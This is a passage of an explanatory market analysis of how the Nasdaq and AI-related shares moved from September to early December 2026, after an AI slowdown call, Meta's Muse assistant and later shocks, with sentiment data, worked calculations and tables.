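That explanation fits Thursday better than Friday, when the Nasdaq 100 gained 0.67% even though yields rose again. The fall in oil prices is a more consistent explanation because it continued through the week, as investors hoped Saudi Arabia would soon reopen the pipeline it had shut down. By Monday 21 September, Brent crude had briefly dropped below $100 and settled at $100.34, about 5% less than a week earlier.

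### Signs that AI spending would continue

Oil can't explain why AI shares did so much better than the rest of the market. From Tuesday's close to Friday's, the Nasdaq 100 rose 2.4% while the Dow fell 0.8%. Chip shares rose on all three days.

By Wednesday the worry about a slowdown had eased, and analysts at Citigroup challenged the reasoning behind Monday's selling. They pointed out that AI developers regard safety and alignment work as needing a lot of computing power, BÖRSE ONLINE reported. More concern about safety could therefore increase demand for chips. This is plausible if a slowdown means extra tests on finished models, which is roughly what Amodei had proposed, but it would be wrong if developers cut the computing power used for training by more than they added for safety research.

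On Thursday, Amazon agreed to buy $8 billion of generators for its data centres from Generac, a maker of power equipment, and Generac's shares rose about 18%. The purchase suggests that Amazon expected to keep building data centres. It was only one order, and it is better evidence of Amazon's long-term plans than of next year's chip purchases. Still, investors who sold chip shares on 14 September had feared that hyperscalers would cut their spending, and Amazon, a hyperscaler, was increasing it.

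Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said he expected chip sales to double in the coming year. BÖRSE ONLINE reported that the remark improved sentiment toward chip shares on Friday. Huang has an interest in predicting strong sales, but he also sees his customers' orders before investors do.

### What Muse does, and why it mattered to investors

Meta launched Muse, an AI agent that serves as a personal assistant, shortly before 21 September. It can, for example, cancel unwanted subscriptions, according to The Business Times. Investors expected such agents to also compare prices, book trips and deal with customer service.

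On Monday 21 September, Meta's shares rose 11.4% after the bank Wells Fargo raised its price target, its estimate of what a share would be worth in future. The Business Times attributes the excitement to Muse's popularity. Neither The Straits Times nor 董 gives user numbers, so it is hard to judge how popular Muse was or whether its users would stay.

Meta's shares had struggled for much of the year because investors doubted that its heavy spending on AI would pay off. Unlike Microsoft or Amazon, it has no large cloud business whose customers pay for its data centres. If many people used Muse every day, Meta could earn revenue from the assistant, perhaps by charging a subscription or taking a commission on what it buys.

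This also explains why Meta and the chipmakers rose together on 21 September, after moving in opposite directions a week earlier. Luria's argument is that investors bought Meta on the 14th because it might spend less. By the 21st they had a reason to think the spending would earn a return. A company that earns money from its data centres will probably build more of them, which is good for both Meta and the chipmakers that supply it.

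Agents also use a lot of computing power while they work. *Nasdaq Jumps 599 Points to Hit a New High* (Venema, 2026) attributes Monday's surge in Intel (12.2%), AMD (about 10%) and Arm (17%) to optimism about Muse. All three make or design central processors, the general-purpose chips that run ordinary software. An assistant that books a trip has to open websites and run other programs, which is mostly work for central processors. This may be why these three gained more than Nvidia's other competitors.

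Meta's assistant is popular but still a long way from making a profit. Each task uses computing power that Meta has to pay for, so the free assistant will lose more money as it gains users until Meta finds a way to charge for it. A few weeks of enthusiasm can't show that hundreds of billions of dollars of investment will pay off.

### The companies that Muse threatened

Shares in banks, insurers and online travel agents fell on Tuesday 22 September because investors feared that Muse would hurt businesses that profit from customers who keep buying something when a better offer exists. The insurer Allstate lost 5.5% that day and the broker Charles Schwab 6.1%. JPMorgan, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo lost up to 4%. n-tv's *KI-Fantasien geben der Wall Street Auftrieb* (2026) describes a worry that Muse could disrupt whole industries, even as it lifted technology shares to new highs.

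Over the full week, Allstate fell 8.9%, the cable company Charter Communications 12% and the gym chain Planet Fitness 14%, according to 董. Insurance customers often renew without checking other prices. Cable customers can sometimes get a discount by threatening to leave, but most people don't want to spend an hour on the phone, and an AI agent could make that call for them.

A gym is one example of how much damage this could do. Suppose it has 1,000 members who each pay $20 a month, and monthly costs of $16,000. It takes in $20,000 and makes a profit of $4,000. If 300 members never come and their assistants cancel half of those memberships, the gym loses $3,000 of income. Its costs stay almost the same, because these people weren't using the showers or the machines. Losing 15% of its members therefore cuts its profit by 75%, to $1,000.

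The numbers are invented, and real companies would respond. A gym might raise its prices or require yearly contracts, and an insurer might refuse to deal with agents. The share prices are evidence of what investors feared, since few customers can have used Muse to leave Allstate within days of Muse's launch.

These losses reverse part of the pattern of 14 September, when chip shares fell and the companies that AI might harm rose.

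### How much of the rebound did Muse cause?

Muse can't have caused the whole rebound, because about 39% of the rise to the record close on Tuesday 22 September came before Meta's shares jumped. The Nasdaq 100 gained 706 points between its close on 15 September and Friday the 18th, then another 1,088 points on the following Monday and Tuesday.

For the Composite, the share of the gain that came before the week of Meta's jump is higher, at about half, because the comparison can run to the end of the second week. The index rose about 540 points from 15 to 18 September and roughly another 530 in the week of the jump. It had still finished the week of the slowdown call 0.7% higher, according to The Brussels Times' *Nasdaq surges to a new record as AI stocks drive Wall Street* (2026).

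Muse was available before Monday, and early enthusiasm may have helped a little in the first week. But the market reports in trend and BÖRSE ONLINE for Thursday and Friday give oil, the Fed and demand for chips as the reasons, and don't mention Muse.

The case that Muse, Meta's new assistant, lifted the market is much stronger for 21 and 22 September, though not everyone credited it. Art Hogan, chief market strategist at B. Riley Wealth, attributed Monday's rise to oil and the 10-year yield, which had fallen back below 5%. He said the two had "shifted from being headwinds to tailwinds", at least in the near term. Bitcoin also rose more than 6% that day, which suggests a wider appetite for risk, since Muse would not explain a rise in Bitcoin.

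Comparing the Nasdaq 100 with the Dow gives a rough estimate of how much oil and yields contributed, as it did for the fall. The Dow rose 0.71% on Monday, while the Nasdaq 100 rose 2.8%. If oil and yields lifted both indexes equally, they account for about a quarter of the Nasdaq 100's gain, and AI news accounts for the rest.

Meta's 11.4% jump could account for only a small part of the index's 2.8% rise. To produce all of it, Meta would have to make up 25% of the index, more than Nasdaq's rules let any company keep after a quarterly review. With a weight of 4%, for example, it would have added less than half a percentage point. Most of the rise had to come from other companies, including AMD, which gained about $90 billion in market value and passed $1 trillion for the first time.

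The size of Muse's effect depends on whether it also lifted the chip shares. It probably did to some extent, as Venema reported, but these shares had already been rallying for several days when Meta jumped. Intel rose 4% on Wednesday after reports that it might make chips with SK Hynix, and Arm, Intel and AMD were among the Nasdaq 100's biggest winners on Thursday, with gains of up to 8.6%.

Tuesday's trading is the best evidence for Muse's role. Travel and insurance shares fell while technology shares rose. Cheaper oil should help travel companies and gives no obvious reason to sell insurers, but fear of AI agents explains the combination well.

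The Nasdaq 100 beat the Dow by 3.2 percentage points from 15 to 18 September, and by 3.3 points on the 21st and 22nd. By this measure, AI shares gained about as much on the rest of the market before Meta's jump as they did afterwards. The Dow is an imperfect yardstick because other news affected it as well. Boeing, for instance, lost 3.7% on the 16th after postponing test flights of a new aircraft. Fear of Muse itself also lowered bank shares, including JPMorgan, on the 22nd, so the second gap overstates the gain from AI enthusiasm alone.

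Monday's rally was also narrower than the record suggests. The large AI companies rose while many other shares did badly. On the Nasdaq exchange, 127 shares hit new lows that day and only 64 hit new highs. In the S&P 500, 29 hit new lows and seven hit new highs.

### Did the index really regain $3 trillion?

董 reports that the Nasdaq 100 regained $3 trillion of market value in the eight trading days between its low on 15 September and the end of the following week. This is much more than the weekly gain of 2%, which would be worth about $800 billion in a $40 trillion index, mostly because the 2% covers only five days and refers to the Nasdaq Composite.

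Even so, $3 trillion seems a little high. The two-day fall of 430 points erased more than $600 billion, or about $1.4 billion a point. The rise from 28,938 to Tuesday's record close was 1,794 points:

1,794 × $1.4 billion ≈ $2.5 trillion

For a gain of $3 trillion, the index would have had to rise about 2,140 points, or 7.4%, to nearly 31,100. That is above the close of 30,807.93 that onvista reported for 2 October, when the index set another record.

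Several things could narrow the gap. If the fall erased $650 billion, which still fits "more than $600 billion", each index point was worth $1.5 billion and the rise to Tuesday's close was $2.7 trillion, which rounds to $3 trillion. The "low" may also be the lowest level during trading on the 15th, which could be below the close. And the companies' total value can rise by a larger percentage than the index, because Nasdaq limits the weight of some of them. But the index had slipped from its peak by Friday, so investors' remaining gain was probably closer to $2 trillion.

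Whichever figure is right, it was several times the loss.

### Which shares regained their losses?

A share that falls 9% has to rise 9.9% to get back to where it started, because the rise begins from a lower price. The table compares the losses of 14 September with the largest or best-documented gains that followed. It leaves out some days, so the gains don't add up to each share's full recovery.

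| Share | Loss on 14 September | Gains during the recovery | Loss regained? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm | −9.7% | +17% on the 21st | Yes |
| Intel | −5.6% | +4% on the 16th, +12.2% on the 21st | Yes |
| AMD | −4.4% | +1.7% on the 16th, about +10% on the 21st | Yes |
| Nvidia | −3.4% | +0.8% on the 16th, +2.5% on the 17th, +1.3% on the 18th | Yes, by the 18th |
| Marvell | −7.3% | +3.6% on the 16th, +5.4% on the 21st | Probably |
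| Lam Research | more than −8% | up to +11% on the 18th | Probably |
| Micron | −5.3% | | Probably |
| CoreWeave | more than −9% over two days | | Unclear |

Nvidia's three gains compounded to 4.7%, more than the 3.5% it needed to make up its loss on Monday the 14th. It recovered that loss before Meta's jump. Nvidia rose less than many other chip shares, but it had also fallen less than most of them on Monday.

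Arm had fallen more than the other large chip designers and then rose the most. We would expect this if investors were reversing the same bet, but Arm's 17% gain was much larger than its loss. Applied to its close on the 14th, Monday's jump would have put Arm 5.7% above its level before the essay.

Lam Research lost just over 9% in two days, so it needed to rise about 10% to recover its losses. On Friday 18 September, Lam, Sandisk and Seagate rose by up to 11%. Lam's gain may not have been the largest of the three, but the chip index rose another 6% over Monday and Tuesday, so Lam had very probably recovered by the end of Tuesday.

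The chip index is also the best guide to Micron's share price. SOX closed at about 11,190 on the 15th, compared with roughly 11,820 before the essay. A 6% gain would have brought it back to that level even if it had not risen from the 16th to the 18th. Micron probably recovered too, because it had fallen slightly less than the index on the 14th and memory shares such as Sandisk took part in the rally. Micron was due to report results on the 30th, which gave investors a separate reason to buy or sell.

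CoreWeave's part in the recovery is the least certain. BÖRSE ONLINE and The Straits Times don't name it among the leading gainers, and the chip index is a poor guide to its shares because the company rents out chips and has large debts. Muse might bring more business to neoclouds such as CoreWeave if it encouraged other developers to launch agents, but the Fed had just made borrowing more expensive. The makers of optical parts, which fell the most on the 14th, are also missing from the lists of leading gainers.

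Chip shares recovered their loss of 14 September but remained below their summer highs, even though the Nasdaq 100 had passed its June record. Meta accounts for some of that difference. It rose on the day of the slowdown call, so it had no loss to recover, and by the end of the following week it was on course for its best month in more than a decade.

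## Had investors really moved from fear to greed?

Share prices fell and then rebounded in September, but most measures of investors' mood point to continued worry. The description of sentiment that "lurches from fear to greed" comes from the headline of a Bloomberg report that The Business Times published on 27 September. Bloomberg based it on price movements and interviews, and described a market caught between the idea that AI will wipe everyone out and the idea that it will cancel unwanted subscriptions.

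### What the interviewed investors said

Nancy Tengler, chief executive of Laffer Tengler Investments, told Bloomberg, "This has been a narrative market and the narrative changes every other week." That supports the idea of a swing. But according to 董's fuller account of the interviews, she also saw widespread scepticism about AI shares and considered it healthy. She didn't want to see euphoria like that of the dot-com bubble in the late 1990s.

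Daniel Pilling, a portfolio manager at Sands Capital, thought investors were perhaps more worried than in May and June. JoAnne Feeney of Advisors Capital Management was more optimistic. She argued that Nvidia and Broadcom, whose shares her firm owned, had become so much cheaper relative to their profits that investors didn't need to believe in five more years of rapid growth to own them. She expected interest in the main suppliers of AI equipment to revive soon, which implies that it hadn't yet.

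Rhys Williams, chief strategist at Wayve Capital Management, came closest to agreeing with the headline. He found the size of the moves in both directions shocking and hard to explain by the companies' profits and prospects. None of the four said investors had become greedy, and Tengler and Pilling described nearly the opposite.

### What small investors said and what they owned

The American Association of Individual Investors (AAII) asks its members every week whether they expect share prices to rise, stay about the same or fall over the next six months. The percentage who expect a rise ("bulls") minus the percentage who expect a fall ("bears") is a simple measure of mood, and its long-run average is +6.5 points.

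Before the slowdown call, a Dow Jones report of 3 September, *SENTIMENT/Viele US-Bären konvertieren zu Bullen* (2026), described a strong swing towards the bulls. Two weeks later, 53.3% of members were bears and only 28.8% were bulls, the fewest in a year, according to 中金在线's *美股逼近历史高位散户却愈发悲观！调查显示看空比例升至53.3% 现金配置明显增加* (2026). The gap between bulls and bears, at −24.5 points, was the lowest since May 2025, although the S&P 500 was only about 2% below its record. The gap had been below its average for nine weeks in a row, even during the improvement in early September.

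Members vote from Thursday to Wednesday, so this survey covered both Amodei's essay and the two-day fall. 中金在线 links the pessimism to oil prices and the Federal Reserve's rate rise. But the Fed announced its decision only on the last afternoon of voting, and Dow Jones' *SENTIMENT/US-Anleger vor Fed-Entscheidung sehr pessimistisch* (2026) dates the change of mood to before the announcement. Fear of a rate rise may still have contributed. Members aren't asked for their reasons, so the survey can't show how many were worried about AI.

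The next survey is the best test of the headline because its voting period included Meta's jump and the index's record. The share of bulls among AAII members rose, but the overall mood remained weak, according to *SENTIMENT/US-Privatanleger bleiben skeptisch* (2026). Members had become a little less gloomy but were still far from greedy.

In mid-September, more than half of AAII members said they held more cash than normal, and 19.1% said they held far more. Yet on 1 October, Daily Chartbook's *AAII allocation to stocks rose to the highest since December 2017* (2026) reported that members had an unusually large share of their portfolios in stocks. Rising stock prices can increase that share without any buying. If someone owns $70 of stocks and $30 of cash and the stocks gain 10%, stocks grow from 70% of the portfolio to 72%. Members can also hold more cash and more stocks than usual at the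 same time if they own fewer bonds.

The high allocation to stocks is the strongest evidence for greed, but it probably took years to build up, so it is a poor measure of any change within two weeks. It does show that AAII members had not acted on their pessimism by selling most of their shares.

Fund flows, the money investors put into funds minus the money they take out, are another way to compare what investors do with what they say. The Business Times writes of hundreds of billions of dollars "sloshing out of – and then back into" AI shares, but those figures are changes in market value, and actual flows can go the other way. Small investors put a record $12 billion into chip funds in the last week of July, when chip shares were near their low. On 14 September small Korean investors bought nearly as many shares as foreigners sold. Every share sold has a buyer, so a falling price doesn't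 mean that all investors are afraid.

### CNN's index and the VIX

CNN's Fear and Greed Index converts market data into a score from 0 (extreme fear) to 100 (extreme greed). It gives equal weight to seven indicators:

- the level of the S&P 500 compared with its average over 125 days
- the number of shares on the New York Stock Exchange at one-year highs compared with the number at one-year lows
- trading volume in rising shares compared with falling ones
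- demand for options that pay out when shares fall, compared with options that pay out when they rise
- the VIX, an index of expected volatility, compared with its recent average
- the return on shares compared with government bonds over 20 days
- the extra interest that risky companies pay to borrow

CNN compares each indicator with its own normal range and averages the results, so the score can stay low during a rally led by a few giant companies. On 21 September, when the Nasdaq Composite set its record, far more shares in the S&P 500 hit new lows than new highs. If the same was true of shares on the New York Stock Exchange, CNN's indicator of new highs and lows there pointed to fear that day. Its indicator of the S&P 500's momentum probably pointed to greed, because the S&P 500 was near its record.

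*Fear & Greed Index Hits 31* (Duprey, 2026) puts the score at 30 by 14 October and 31 a week later. It calls this "Extreme Fear", but CNN uses that label only for scores below 25 and classes 31 as "Fear". Any greed the index showed in late September had gone within three weeks.

The VIX, often called Wall Street's fear gauge, measures how much options traders expect the S&P 500 to move over the next 30 days. An option works like insurance against a price change, so options cost more when traders expect large moves. The VIX turns these prices into a yearly percentage. Dividing by the square root of 252, the number of trading days in a year, gives the expected size of a typical daily move. For a VIX of 20, which is close to its long-run average, this is

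20% ÷ √252 ≈ 1.3%.

The S&P 500's loss of about 0.5% on 14 September would be unremarkable even in a calm market. *Wall Street Fear Gauge Hits March High As Anthropic (ANT) IPO Surge* (Prior, 2026) reports that on 19 November the VIX reached its highest level since March, so it must have been lower than that throughout September. By this measure, the fear in the headline was mild, at least for the market as a whole.

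The VIX may not reflect fear that concerns only some companies. If an index consists of two equally large companies, and one rises 5% while the other falls 5%, the index doesn't move. Something similar happened on 14 September, when chip shares fell and most hyperscalers rose. A low VIX is also consistent with either greed or calm, since it only means that traders expect small moves.

### Why a record index need not mean greed

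Investors' enthusiasm was narrow in September, whereas greedy investors would normally buy more than one kind of share. The Nasdaq Composite gained 1.9% that month, but the Dow lost 4.2% and the Russell 2000, an index of small US companies, lost 5.4%, according to TheStreet Pro's *Cool Inflation Print Overshadowed by Rising Yields as Stocks Stumble Into Quarter-End*. Of the S&P 500's eleven sectors, only technology and communication services rose, and rising bond yields hurt many of the others. The enthusiasm did not extend to every AI share either.

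Nvidia is the clearest example. 董 reports that its forward price-earnings ratio had recently dropped below 17, half its 2025 peak and the lowest in more than a decade. A ratio can halve without any fall in the share price if expected profit doubles.

The inverse of the ratio, expected profit as a percentage of the share price, can be compared with a bond yield. At a ratio of 17, it is 1 ÷ 17, or 5.9%. At 34, roughly the 2025 peak, it is 2.9%. The 10-year Treasury yield was about 5.3% at the end of September 2026, TheStreet Pro reported, so a buyer of Nvidia shares got slightly more expected profit per dollar than a bond would have paid in interest. Investors usually accept much less from a company they are confident will keep growing.

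This supports Feeney's argument that Nvidia doesn't need five years of rapid growth to be a reasonable investment. But the ratio of 17 depends on the profit forecast. If customers cut their orders and Nvidia earns half the forecast profit, investors who bought at that ratio will have paid 34 times actual profit. Higher interest rates also explain part of the drop in the ratio. The low ratio is good evidence against greed for Nvidia's shares, but it doesn't prove that they were cheap.

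### Can fundamentals explain swings this large?

Williams's doubts are more convincing for individual shares than for the index. A 1.5% fall in the Nasdaq 100 needs no special explanation, but Arm lost 9.7% on one Monday and gained 17% on the next. The simplest formula for the value of a growing company is

price = next year's payout to shareholders ÷ (r − g),

where r is the yearly return that investors demand and g is the rate at which they expect payouts to grow. Suppose r is 9% and g is 6%. If investors raise their growth forecast to 6.4%, the denominator shrinks from 3% to 2.6% and the price rises by 15%. For a slower-growing company with a g of 3%, the same change of 0.4 points adds only 7%.

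So small changes in long-term forecasts can justify large price movements, especially for companies whose value lies mostly in future growth. It is harder to see why investors should have lowered their forecasts for the coming decades on one Monday and then raised them by even more a week later, largely because of a new assistant.

Trading habits may explain some of this. Albert Bridge Capital's *AI Peaks and Valleys, Short-Termism, and Stock Price Discovery* (2026) blames hedge funds that divide their money among many teams of traders. These funds quickly move money from losing teams to winning ones. A falling share price then forces some holders to sell, which lowers it further, and the same process exaggerates gains. Index funds rarely trade, so the remaining traders have more influence on prices. The article also mentions options that expire on the day people buy them, and cites estimates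 that small investors account for nearly a third of trading. Albert Bridge, a fund manager, presents such mispricing as an opportunity for patient investors like itself, but the mechanism is plausible.

In *Short-Term Market Moves Won't Give Us the Answers on AI*, Wiggins (2026) adds that many traders react to how they think others will respond to the news, whether or not the news matters. Long-term investors, unsure what AI is worth, then overreact too. He calls the result "repeated mini-cycles of euphoria and gloom" and warns against treating each one as a verdict on AI.

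The cycles had begun before September, and June was less uniformly cheerful than Pilling remembered. On 5 June a strong jobs report triggered a one-day fall of 4.8% in the Nasdaq 100, more than three times its two-day loss after the essay. In the following days technology alternated between being the best and the worst performing sector in the S&P 500. Wallstreetcn reported at the time that the research firm 22V's rough measure of how quickly the market switches between fear and greed was higher than 94% of past readings.

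### Two earlier scares

On 27 January 2025 Nvidia's shares fell 17% after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that seemed to rival the best American ones but cost much less to train. Investors feared that greater efficiency would reduce developers' need for chips. In September 2026 they again feared lower demand for chips, this time because of a deliberate slowdown. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value that day in January, about as much as the whole Nasdaq 100 lost on 14 and 15 September.

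Nvidia needed a 20% gain to make up its 17% loss, which took until June 2025, partly because of the tariff shock that April. Meanwhile, the hyperscalers had kept increasing their spending on data centres. 董's conclusion that the panic was exaggerated is right about chip demand over the following year. The underlying worry returned in July 2026 with Moonshot's Kimi K3.

The second scare came in early 2026, when new tools from Anthropic led investors to sell shares in companies ranging from software makers to asset managers. They feared that AI would do work that these companies charge for. 董 considers this panic exaggerated too, but the evidence for that is weaker. Investors did move money into business software in July. But Choe reported that shares in Adobe, Intuit and Autodesk jumped on 14 September on the prospect of slower AI progress, which would be unlikely if investors had stopped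 worrying. The following week, Muse raised similar fears about insurers, banks and travel agents.

The Nasdaq 100 fell after the slowdown call and recovered in only three trading days. The fall was much smaller than Nvidia's in 2025, so the quick recovery is weak evidence that the fear was unfounded. Investors can gradually learn from quarterly orders whether efficient models reduce demand for chips, but the AI companies could revive the fear of a slowdown at any time with a single announcement.

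## Did the rebound last?

The rebound lasted about six weeks. The Nasdaq 100 kept rising until 6 October, when it closed at a record 31,224, but on 30 October it closed below its 15 September low. By 4 December it was at about 26,890, 7% below that low and 11% to 12% below its 25 September level. Reports attribute these falls to interest rates, debt, politics, doubts about the return on AI spending, and trouble at Nvidia, but none attributes them to fear of AI itself.

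| Date | Nasdaq 100 close | Compared with 15 September | Compared with 25 September | Main reasons reports gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 October | 31,224.47 | +8% | about +3% | |
| 30 October | 28,384.85 | −2% | about −6% | Intel's forecast, doubts about AI spending |
| 20 November | about 25,100 | −13% | about −17% | Nvidia, credit, AI spending |
| 30 November | 27,065.43 | −6% | about −11% | Technology recovery |
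| 4 December | about 26,890 | −7% | about −11% | OpenAI's revenue, Nvidia |

The comparison with 25 September uses 30,350, the midpoint of the likely range for that day. The 20 November level is an estimate based on the Nasdaq Composite, because the Nasdaq 100 was about 1.11 times the Composite both before and after that date.

### October: interest rates and debt

The index set a record of 30,807.93 on 2 October and gained another 1.4% in the next two sessions. Around this time, Micron reported its quarterly results and Nvidia announced a record share buyback, which spreads its profit over fewer shares.

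Chip shares then fell for eight trading days in a row. This was the SOX's longest run of declines since October 2008, and the index lost about 15.7%, according to The Straits Times' *Nasdaq climbs as US chip and AI-linked stocks bounce back* (2026). In the week to 16 October, the Nasdaq 100 fell about 5.5%. The Composite lost 4.48% while the Dow rose 0.68%, the widest weekly gap between the two since July 2002, according to EconoTimes' *Nasdaq Drops 4.48% as Dow Rises 0.68%* (2026). The Composite ended that week at 26,140, only 0.6% above its 15 September close.

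Investors feared that rising interest rates would reduce investment in AI, according to CNA's *Nasdaq slides to near one-month low as AI rout deepens* (2026). New data also pointed to growing price pressures. CoreWeave lost more than a quarter of its value in the week because of worries about its $50 billion of debt. Refinancing all of that debt at an interest rate one percentage point higher would cost it another $500 million a year. The Dow's gain suggests investors saw higher rates mainly as a problem for companies that borrow to build data centres.

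SOX rose 1.6% on Monday 19 October. Michael James of Rosenblatt Securities told Reuters that nothing had changed since Friday, "other than nothing bad happened over the weekend". The recovery ended on Thursday 22 October, when the Nasdaq led the market down again. dpa-AFX attributed the fall to renewed concerns about AI in *Nasdaq Pulls Back Sharply As AI Concerns Resurface* (2026).

### Intel's forecast

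On Thursday 29 October the Nasdaq 100 closed at about 29,400, almost exactly its level before Amodei's essay. It lost 3.46% the next day, more than twice its two-day loss in September. It fell as far as 10.0% below its record that day but closed 9.1% below. Ehsan (2026) explains in *The Nasdaq 100 Briefly Fell Into a Correction as the AI Trade* that this didn't count as a correction, because traders normally define one by closing prices.

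Intel caused much of the decline. Its shares fell 28.6% after it forecast fourth-quarter revenue of $15 billion to $16 billion, down from $16.5 billion in the third quarter. It also expected its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, to drop from 44.1% to 38%. At the midpoint of the revenue forecast, gross profit would fall 19%, from about $7.3 billion to $5.9 billion.

Intel's forecast was weak evidence against demand for AI. The company said data centre demand for its chips exceeded what it could supply, and it warned of a slowdown in the personal computer market linked to memory prices. SOX still fell 7.2% that day. Ehsan attributes the fall to investors beginning to doubt that hundreds of billions of dollars of data centre spending would pay off. Joe Tigay, a portfolio manager at Equity Armor Investments, said the AI trade was moving into the "show me" phase.

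This worry is nearly the opposite of September's. On 14 September, investors sold chip shares because they feared the hyperscalers might stop spending. In late October, Amazon confirmed that it would spend about $220 billion in 2026, and investors worried that such spending would continue without earning enough. By Luria's argument, a slowdown would have partly solved the second problem, at least for the companies doing the spending.

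Investors had some reasons for optimism at the end of October. The index had fallen more than 10% below a record twice in 2026, to 23,132.77 on 27 March and to 27,192 on 29 July, and had gone on to set new records both times. The VIX jumped to 23.93 during the day but closed at 19.41, which Ehsan took as a sign that forced selling had eased. Investors who bought on that basis did badly over the next three weeks.

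### The election and the data centres

On Thursday 5 November, two days after the midterm elections, the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%, its largest one-day loss since the tariff shock of April 2025, leaving it almost 12% below its 6 October record. Lee (2026) reports in *Investors wipe US$2.5 trillion off Nasdaq as blue tsunami prompts AI fears* that investors expected the victorious Democrats to hold up data centre construction. Michael O'Rourke, chief market strategist at JonesTrading, thought the party's wins in governors' races mattered most. Voters had also overwhelmingly backed moratoriums on data centres.

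Lee names two further causes of the falls. Higher interest rates had already made it harder for smaller AI companies to raise money, and many of the shares had risen so far that analysts weren't entirely surprised when they fell.

Of the later falls, the one on 5 November most resembles September's. Both times, investors feared that somebody would deliberately limit the growth of AI, and they sold chip shares. SOX was down more than 8% at one point that day, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tech Stocks Give Back Post-Election Gains as Chipmakers Fall* (2026).

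But the whole market's loss of 5.5% was about ten times the Composite's 0.56% loss on 14 September, when gains elsewhere offset most of the fall in chip shares. With a loss that large, gains elsewhere can't have offset the fall to the same extent. One possible reason is that a cloud company may need fewer data centres if AI progress slows, whereas a state ban on building them doesn't reduce demand for computing, so the company may have to turn customers away.

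AI shares recovered quickly at first. By Wednesday 11 November the S&P 500 had regained nearly all of its loss, and CoreWeave rose 24.7% that day, as Choe reported in *AI stocks rebound as Wall Street rallies, Nasdaq gains 1.6%* (2026). The Nasdaq Composite recovered less, ending the week at about 25,135, 3% below its 15 September close.

### Nvidia's troubles and Anthropic's listing

Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November, amid a scandal over an affair that members of Congress later treated as a national security matter. Kiplinger's *Stocks Slip as Wall Street Weighs Nvidia's CEO Crisis* reports that the Nasdaq dropped sharply when trading began but soon steadied. The larger reaction came the following Monday, when Nvidia fell 4.2% and SOX 4.6%. Reuters' *Wall Street slumps on AI jitters ahead of Nvidia results, Anthropic IPO* (2026) attributes these falls to the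 resignation.

Investors hoped two events that week would revive AI shares. Nvidia reported strong results and raised its revenue outlook for 2027. Then, on Thursday 19 November, Anthropic went public at $83 a share in the largest stock-market listing ever. The shares reached $115.10 soon after trading began and closed at roughly $97, about 17% above the offer price.

Neither event helped the market. The Dow fell 1,100 points, or about 2.2%, that Thursday. Dittman writes in *Dow Drops 1,100 Points as Anthropic Pops 17%* (2026) that technology was not the main drag. Walmart fell after giving a weak sales forecast, and traders put the chance of a December rate rise at 94%, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street ends sharply lower as Anthropic’s debut fails to revive AI* (2026). Chipmakers slid too, led by Nvidia and AMD.

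Technology was the main drag on the market on Friday 20 November. The Composite fell 5.28% to 22,617.73, and the S&P 500's technology sector lost 7.11%. Nvidia fell 14% after reports that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, was examining its accounting. CoreWeave lost 12%. Anthropic fell 8.5% to $88.91, which was 23% below Thursday's high but still 7% above the offer price.

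The Composite lost 10% over the week. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI rout deepens* (2026) calls it the worst week for the main indexes since April 2025. It was the Nasdaq 100's worst week since the Covid crash of 2020, according to Free Press Journal's *Nasdaq 100 Sees Worst Weekly Rout Since Covid-19 Crash* (2026). The index had now lost almost a fifth of its value since 6 October.

*Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026) lists several causes: falling confidence in AI spending, tighter credit, the scandal and accounting inquiry at Nvidia, the votes against data centres, and possible new controls on chip exports. Nvidia's problems can't be the whole explanation, because AMD, Micron and Broadcom each fell more than 10% on Friday without a scandal. These problems may still have contributed to the other companies' losses. Nvidia invests in other AI companies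 as well as supplying them, so doubts about its accounts also raise doubts about how much of the industry's demand is real.

Rising interest rates don't explain that Friday's drop in shares well. The 10-year Treasury yield fell by as much as 0.14 percentage points, to 4.91%, because investors were buying government bonds for safety. Rising rates had been a better explanation for the fall in AI shares in October.

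The market swung both ways over the following days. The Nasdaq 100 gained more than 6% on Monday 23 November. On Tuesday AI shares fell again while much of the rest of the market rose (Choe, *Drops for Nvidia, Anthropic and other AI stocks drag the U.S. market*, 2026). By midday on Friday 27 November the Nasdaq was up 2% and Sandisk was up 14.2% (EconoTimes, *Nasdaq Gains 2% as AI and Chip Shares Rebound at Midday*, 2026).

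### Did anyone sell because they feared AI?

In reports on the falls of October and November, phrases such as "AI concerns" and "AI fears" mean concern about the profits of AI companies, the cost of their data centres or the rules they might face. None of these reports says that investors sold because they feared human extinction, a loss of control or an AI attack.

The election comes closest to an exception, because some people who voted for a moratorium on data centres may well have been worried about AI itself, and investors then reacted to the vote. But O'Rourke and others describe the investors as worried about there being fewer data centres.

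The reasons given in market reports are journalists' and traders' explanations, usually from the same day, and several problems arrived at once. These explanations are better evidence of what people in the market were discussing than of what moved prices. The slowdown call dominated coverage in September, so its absence from most of these reports suggests that people in the market were discussing it less.

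### A second test on 30 November

On Monday 30 November Amodei published a second essay, disclosing that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. He wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay, and Anthropic would extend it if its progress on safety and security was not satisfactory by January. He also called for laws to slow the most advanced AI development, including limits on recursive self-improvement without meaningful human oversight. OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on AI capability the same day.

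In one respect this was a stronger signal than September's. Luria had doubted the first call because no laboratory had announced it was halting any training, but now a leading developer had postponed a training run. If investors still believed that slower development would reduce chip sales, chip shares should have fallen.

| Index | 14 September | 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq 100 | −0.82% | +1.27% |
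| Nasdaq Composite | −0.56% | +1.45% |
| S&P 500 | −0.48% | +0.65% |
| Dow | −0.29% | +0.10% |

International Business Times' *Anthropic shares jump 15% after CEO calls for limits on advanced AI* (2026) attributes the gains on 30 November to technology shares that "kept regaining ground". The Nasdaq 100 beat the Dow by more than a percentage point that day, whereas on 14 September a fall of almost 6% in chip shares was enough to pull it down by more than the Dow. A repeat of September's split between chipmakers and hyperscalers is therefore unlikely, though the indexes don't show exactly how either group moved.

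Anthropic's own shares rose more than 15% on Monday. This probably explains why the Composite gained more than the Nasdaq 100, which Anthropic had not been listed long enough to join. The jump may have had little to do with the essay, because the shares had already been rising and were up 10.5% at midday on the previous trading day. Still, investors may have liked the delay, since a six-week postponement defers some costs and laws that bind every developer would suit a company near the front of the field.

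The next few days don't show a delayed version of September's reaction either:

- On Tuesday 1 December the recovery in technology shares continued, as dpa-AFX reported.
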